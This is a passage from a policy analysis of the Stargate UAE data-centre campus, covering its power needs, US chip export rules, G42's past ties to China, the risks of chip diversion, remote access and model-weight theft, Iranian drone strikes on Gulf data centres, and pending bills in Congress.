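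OpenAI's ties to Abu Dhabi have grown in the meantime. In November, Lee (2026) wrote in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that the company had signed agreements there on energy, investment and public services, and that regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

### Powering the campus

The campus is to use nuclear, solar and gas power. Running it at 5 GW all year would take 43.8 terawatt-hours (TWh), about a quarter of the UAE's annual demand of 173 TWh. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) gives the same share.

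The full campus would need nearly all of the 5.6 GW capacity of the UAE's four nuclear reactors at Barakah, which already supply homes and industry. Solar power is cheap in Abu Dhabi but needs batteries to last through the night. The Emirati companies Masdar and EWEC are building a solar plant that they aim to finish in 2027. It would have 5.2 GW of panels and enough storage to deliver a steady 1 GW, which would cover Stargate UAE's computing load but not its cooling as well. Gas will probably have to supply much of the remaining steady power unless the UAE builds several more such plants.

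The consultancy Wood Mackenzie seems to expect a much slower build-out than the official plan. Chambers cites its estimate that Emirati data centres used about 3 TWh in 2025 and will use a little over 6 TWh in 2030. Stargate UAE alone would use nearly 9 TWh a year at full load, so either the forecast is too low or much of the first gigawatt will be idle or unfinished in 2030. Wood Mackenzie also allows for far higher demand in a more optimistic case, which might require new gas turbines.

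The grid may also need work. In May 2025, the UAE's energy minister, Suhail al-Mazrouei, said there was too little planning and investment to replace older grids, Argus Media reported.

### What the July 2026 rule allows

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE out of groups D:3 and D:4 and into A:5. It was the first Arab country to reach that group, according to Ata (2026), in *Major US boost for UAE*. For most countries, A:5 status means that BIS does not enforce the licence requirement for advanced chips. The UAE is an exception. Under the text in Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, chips going there still need a licence unless the final recipient and every end user are on a list of approved entities. The list has three parts:

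- **UAE government agencies**, including the armed forces. State-owned corporations do not qualify, and neither do the agencies' contractors or grantees.
- **G42 and Core42**, its cloud business.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries**: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

The list omits MGX, though BIS says it intends to review licence applications involving the fund favourably. It also omits Anthropic and the telecom company du. Du is building a $544 million data centre with Microsoft, so it matters which of them receives the chips. It is less clear whether TII and MBZUAI are covered, because the rule names neither and does not say whether an emirate's institutions count as agencies of the UAE. They can avoid the question by renting computing power from G42.

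Other companies can apply to join. The Commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser. For an approved company, the rule sets no limit on the number of chips and does not forbid training a frontier model. Separate US controls on dangerous users and uses, such as weapons programmes, still apply.

### Why G42 may become American

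G42 and Core42 are on the list only temporarily. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS expects them to "become U.S. companies" by then, and if they do not, they will have to apply to keep their status. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define the phrase.

This deadline gives G42 a strong reason to seek American owners, and may help explain its preliminary talks about selling a majority of its shares. Selling a minority stake might not be enough. Elsewhere in its chip rules, BIS looks at where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. G42 could move its head office to the United States and leave Sheikh Tahnoon in charge, or it could sell control and stay in Abu Dhabi. BIS would have to decide whether either change was enough.

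If G42 missed the deadline, its data centres would keep the chips they already have, since the approval concerns new deliveries and transfers. But the company would have to apply for licences again while Stargate UAE was still under construction. Oracle and OpenAI could still import chips for their own use, so the cluster might continue with American-owned hardware.

### Saudi Arabia's position

Saudi Arabia has no such list. It remains in D:4, so even an American company needs a licence to ship the best chips to its own data centre in Riyadh. Washington can therefore slow Amazon's and xAI's plans, as well as Humain's, by leaving applications unanswered.

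Morgan Lewis expects the UAE's rule to serve as a template if Washington offers similar terms to other Gulf states. Saudi Arabia might find some of those terms harder to accept. PIF and Aramco now own all of Humain, and American majority ownership would conflict with its role as the kingdom's national champion.

### Chinese customers and remote access

Until November 2026, US rules let a Chinese developer that could not buy Nvidia's best chips rent them in a foreign data centre. BIS had taken the view since 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

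The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes much of that gap. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. BIS set the threshold at 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s or to 200 GB300s, which would fit in three Nvidia racks.

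Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between "linked" data centres, which share work over a network. BIS adds up the computing power at these centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If a Saudi operator rented a Chinese company 500 H100s in Riyadh and 400 in a linked centre in Dammam, neither site would exceed the limit alone, but the combined total of about 14 million TPP would require a licence.

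The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips arrive. The Gulf operator may then have to apply for the licence, even if it was not a party to the original sale. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing access to future chips. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of these older arrangements could be challenged.

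Chinese companies can still rent smaller amounts without a licence under this rule, and BIS will consider larger requests case by case. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, so a Chinese shopping or video app could use Gulf chips to choose what its users see. Training a large language model on thousands of chips would need approval.

The rule probably changes little at Stargate UAE, where the 2025 framework already limited access to American and approved providers. It matters more for other data centres in the Gulf, especially in Saudi Arabia, where operators looking for foreign customers must now investigate who ultimately owns those customers. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Possible penalties include new licence requirements and a lower export status, so the UAE could lose the place in A:5 that it gained in July.

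## Is it wise to put frontier computing power in the Gulf?

The case for putting frontier computing power in the Gulf is reasonably strong when American companies run the data centres and use them to serve customers in the region. It is weaker for the largest clusters, because they could hold the weights of the best American models within range of Iranian drones, under security terms that are mostly unpublished. Much of the dispute is about whether to trust G42, and the most serious allegations against the company come from unnamed officials.

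### The case for building there

Supporters' first argument is that if Washington refuses to sell AI chips to Gulf states, they will turn to Huawei, China's leading designer of such chips, and other countries may follow. This argument predates the Trump administration. Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, welcomed Microsoft's investment in G42 because it pushed out Huawei. He said Washington wanted "trusted digital infrastructure" in countries where it has a strong military or economic presence.

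In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, Mohammed Soliman makes the broader argument that the United States should add its partners' computing power to its own. He describes the contest with China as a "compute marathon", in which the side with more computing power gets more capable AI and can use it more widely. He adds that American companies could serve Asia and Africa from the Gulf, and that countries that build on American technology early would be less likely to choose Chinese alternatives.

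The Trump administration adds that the UAE has earned the chips. In the Federal Register, BIS cites the country's status as a Major Defense Partner, its help during Operation Epic Fury (the 2026 American campaign against Iran) and its investments in the United States, which the agency values at over $1 trillion.

How much Gulf data centres add to American capacity depends on what is scarce. If American data centres lack electricity, chips that would have waited for a grid connection in Virginia can start work sooner in Abu Dhabi. But if TSMC's output is the limit, each chip sent to Abu Dhabi leaves one fewer for American sites. BIS says its July rule will not compromise construction at home, but it gives no figures in its explanation.

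The Huawei argument was also weaker in 2025 than it sounded. In June, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for China. The UAE was then negotiating for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's much faster chips a year, which Huawei could not have replaced. Supporters can reply that Huawei's output will grow and that engineers who have learned Nvidia's software will be reluctant to switch.

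### What is known about G42 and China

G42 does not dispute that it worked with Chinese companies. In December 2023 it said it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides," according to Fortune (2023).

A month later the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) asked the Commerce Department to investigate. The committee wrote that G42 had active relationships with Huawei and the genetics company BGI. BIS had already put some BGI subsidiaries on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations it names. The committee wanted BIS to consider adding G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates, including Inception, the unit that helped build Jais. It also alleged that Xiao was affiliated with a network of companies that supported the Chinese military, but it cited only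 "documents reviewed by the Committee", so outsiders cannot check the claim.

G42 answered that some Chinese partnerships were standard practice for a global technology company, SpaceWar reported. BIS has since named G42 as an approved buyer.

Other allegations rest on anonymous sources. In November 2023 the New York Times cited officials speaking on background who said the CIA had written a classified report on Xiao, according to Fortune (2023). A more serious Financial Times report from October 2025, summarised in Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, said American intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had given Huawei technology, including software to optimise missile flight, which China used to improve two air-to-air missiles. It was unclear whether G42 knew of the military use, and the UAE may not have broken any law.

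FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, calls the missile report unconfirmed but still suggests that the US consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. If the report is accurate, the transfer happened before G42 promised to cut its Chinese ties, so it would be a reason to doubt the company's past judgement but not evidence that it broke the promise.

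The divestments are harder to assess. In 2024 another Abu Dhabi investment firm, Lunate, took over G42's China fund. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan staff report, treats this as a possible attempt to hide G42's ties to China. G42 gave up the holdings, but they stayed within Abu Dhabi's small circle of investors.

The US government probably knows more about G42's Chinese ties than it has published. In July 2024 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party released a letter in which lawmakers asked for a formal intelligence assessment of those ties. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation* relays a Wall Street Journal account of a former CIA operative who first investigated the ties and later helped Abu Dhabi meet American security demands. The government may have good reasons to trust G42, but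 the public can't check them.

Saudi Arabia has Chinese partners too. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, and in 2024 Aramco's venture fund Prosperity7 reportedly invested in Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. The US added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025. Aramco's investments matter more now that it owns 49% of Humain, although none of the military allegations above involve Humain.

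### Three ways for the technology to leak

Even a trustworthy partner can lose control of chips or models. The risks differ, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

| Route | Main safeguards | Are the terms public? |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion: someone moves chips to an unapproved buyer | Licences, the UAE's approved list, inspections and tracking software | The export rules are, but the security conditions attached to the November 2025 approvals were still unpublished in January 2026 |
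| Remote access: a Chinese company rents the chips | The November 2026 licence rule and checks on customers | The rule is, but operators' own checks mostly are not |
| Weight theft: someone copies a trained model | Security conditions in licences and the companies' own defences | Mostly not |

**Diversion** is probably the easiest of the three to detect in a large data centre. A GB300 rack weighs more than a tonne, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that an inspector could count the racks. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE. But smaller servers are easier to hide, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged in December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

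Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes this as part of a wider compliance push. The company gave no start date, and researchers at Georgetown University's CSET put the accuracy of such location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Checks that accurate could show that a chip had moved from Abu Dhabi to Shenzhen, but not to a warehouse across town.

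**Remote access** was the main worry of critics quoted after the July rule. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports their fear that G42's computing power could end up rented to Beijing. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary inaccurate and said the new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The November rule has since answered part of the criticism, and Nvidia plans to apply it worldwide. The rule is weakest at establishing who the customer is, because a front company in Singapore can hide a Chinese owner and an operator with spare capacity has little commercial reason to look closely.

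**Weight theft** could do the most damage, because someone who copies a model's weights gets the trained model without paying to train it. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model the size of the largest K2 Horizon take up 375 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. K2 Horizon is free to download, but OpenAI's best models are not, and a data centre that serves them must hold their weights. A thief could break in over the network, recruit an employee or tamper with the machines.

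Export lists and limits on renting chips do not stop any of this. BIS's explanation of the July rule does not mention model weights. Soliman, who supports the exports, wants the Commerce Department to publish its "rigorous security and reporting requirements", including those for physical security and cybersecurity. G42 announced its own "Assurance Compute Framework" in February 2026 as part of a State Department programme on AI supply chains. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee object that this lets G42 help define the standards it will have to meet. OpenAI could limit the damage by keeping its strongest models out of the UAE, though that would make the campus less useful.

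### Who would have leverage over whom?

Supporters expect dependence on American chips to keep the Gulf close to Washington. Chips age quickly, so a state that wants to stay near the frontier needs new ones every few years, and Washington can refuse to supply them each time. Such pressure has worked before, when G42 dropped its Chinese suppliers to keep its American ones. It has also failed, as when the Biden administration pressed the UAE in 2021 to stop a Chinese port project near Abu Dhabi that it suspected of having a military purpose. Leaked intelligence from 2023 suggested that work was continuing, according to Middle East Eye.

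Both governments also depend on one supplier, Nvidia. After Huang resigned from the company in November 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, that he expected it to honour its Gulf contracts but pay more attention to compliance and announce fewer new deals. Huang then returned on 23 November, but compliance still tightened a week later. Soliman told Hancock that the relationship would survive because the deals with G42 and Humain are based on agreements between governments.

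The UAE can also gain leverage over the United States. Washington can block the next shipment, but it cannot easily recover chips already in Abu Dhabi. If OpenAI came to rely on a gigawatt of computing there, the UAE could threaten to cut the power or delay permits in a dispute, and OpenAI would have to find capacity elsewhere to replace about half a million chips. OpenAI would then have a strong reason to lobby Washington on Abu Dhabi's behalf.

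For now Washington has more leverage over hardware, since Stargate UAE is not yet known to be running. MGX's minority stakes give it no control over American developers, but its money gives it some influence, because a company that needs tens of billions of dollars will be reluctant to offend an investor who can supply them.

### Surveillance and repression

The UAE and Saudi Arabia allow little political opposition, and the UAE has a record of digital surveillance. The Senate Banking Democrats cite press reports that Xiao previously ran a messaging app that American intelligence agencies identified as an Emirati government spying tool. The 2024 House letter also links him to a subsidiary of DarkMatter, an Emirati company that developed spyware, and notes that the State Department had fined former American employees of the company for breaking arms-export law.

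Language models make surveillance cheaper because they can read what used to require human analysts. But this takes surprisingly little computing power. Suppose a government wanted a 32B-parameter model to read transcripts of ten minutes of phone calls a day from each of the UAE's 11 million residents:

- At 150 words a minute and the Jais 3 tokeniser's 1.86 tokens per Arabic word, that is about 31 billion tokens a day.
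- A model needs roughly two operations per parameter to read a token, so the job takes about 2 × 10²¹ operations a day, or 23 quadrillion a second.
- A GB300 does about 5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second at its peak. At 30% of that speed, the work would need around 15 chips.

Transcribing the calls would take more, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of G42's 35,000-chip allowance. Refusing to build a frontier cluster would therefore do little to prevent this kind of surveillance, which a government could run with open-weight models on older hardware. The stronger objection is that the United States is giving up a say in how Emirati agencies use its technology. The July rule exempts those agencies from chip licences and gives them an easier route to other items that BIS controls for reasons that include crime control. The published test for adding companies to that route covers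 national security, foreign policy and the applicant's compliance record, but does not list human rights separately.

American cloud companies can set terms of use and cut off customers who break them. This may restrain a ministry that rents from Microsoft, but it doesn't restrain an agency that owns its servers.

### The Trump family's dealings with Abu Dhabi

Some critics think the decision to sell was corrupt. Most of their evidence concerns World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump and his sons launched in 2024 with Steve Witkoff, later Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. The Senate Banking Democrats' report, drawing largely on the Wall Street Journal, describes two deals:

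- Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon reportedly agreed to pay half a billion dollars for 49% of World Liberty. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and the Witkoff family at least $31 million. Xiao and G42's general counsel joined World Liberty's board.
- In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would use its stablecoin, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for a dollar. The issuer invests the dollars it receives and keeps the interest. At 4%, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year, and Bloomberg estimated the Trump family's share at about $30 million.

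The two governments announced the Abu Dhabi campus two weeks after the second deal. When BIS promised in July 2026 to review MGX's chip applications favourably, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attacked the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify, according to the CNBC story *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

Trump could have a conflict of interest even if his children manage his assets in a trust, because a president can know what his family owns and benefit from it later. The White House has repeatedly said that his assets are in such a trust and that he has no conflict.

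The Democrats' report lists ten policy steps that helped the UAE and says they raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. It shows a serious conflict of interest but does not prove such an exchange. Some of the steps have other explanations. Scrapping the Diffusion Rule lifted caps on most of the world, and Humain received the same allowance as G42 in November 2025 without being part of either deal. The rule favouring MGX is harder to explain, since it singles out the fund by name and gives no reason.

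### Data centres as targets

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Amazon said drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and landed near a third in Bahrain, damaging it, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and Kahn (2026) describes failures in banking and payments. Drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain operations again later that month.

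*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, suggests that this may have been the first time anyone targeted data centres in a war. It also reports that Iran threatened other data centres in the region. The American military uses Amazon's cloud, including to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, so Iran could see these sites as part of the American war effort. This exposes a tension in Washington's case, because BIS rewards the UAE for its help against Iran, but the same alliance makes American servers there a target.

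Cloud companies protect customers by keeping copies of their data in several nearby data centres, assuming that only one will fail at a time, but drones can hit two in one night. Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* (2026) reported that Amazon advised customers in Bahrain to move their work to other regions after the second disruption. A bank may be able to do that within days if the law lets its data leave the country. A frontier developer could save its model elsewhere but would struggle to find hundreds of thousands of spare chips.

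The UAE's plan to spread the later stages of its campus over several sites reduces what a single attack could destroy, but it does not reduce the risk to Stargate's first gigawatt, which remains in one place. It also makes the campus less suitable for training one very large model, because chips in separate cities exchange data more slowly than chips in one building.

### The bills before Congress

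Congress may soon tighten the rules through the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate version in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate's had cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

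*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reported that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December. By then, congressional leaders needed only his approval to attach three bills to the defence package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Leaders expected to release the text within days, but Congress had not yet passed it.

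The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, which includes the GB300, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, so a future administration could not restore that access just by withdrawing the November rule. Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced-chip sales. Whether this review would cover sales to Saudi Arabia depends on the final text. The UAE's approved buyers would be less exposed to it, since they no longer need licences.

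The Chip Security Act would affect the Gulf more directly. It would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. This would make Nvidia's promise a legal duty and extend that duty to Nvidia's competitors. The third bill, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment and matters little to countries that do not make advanced chips.
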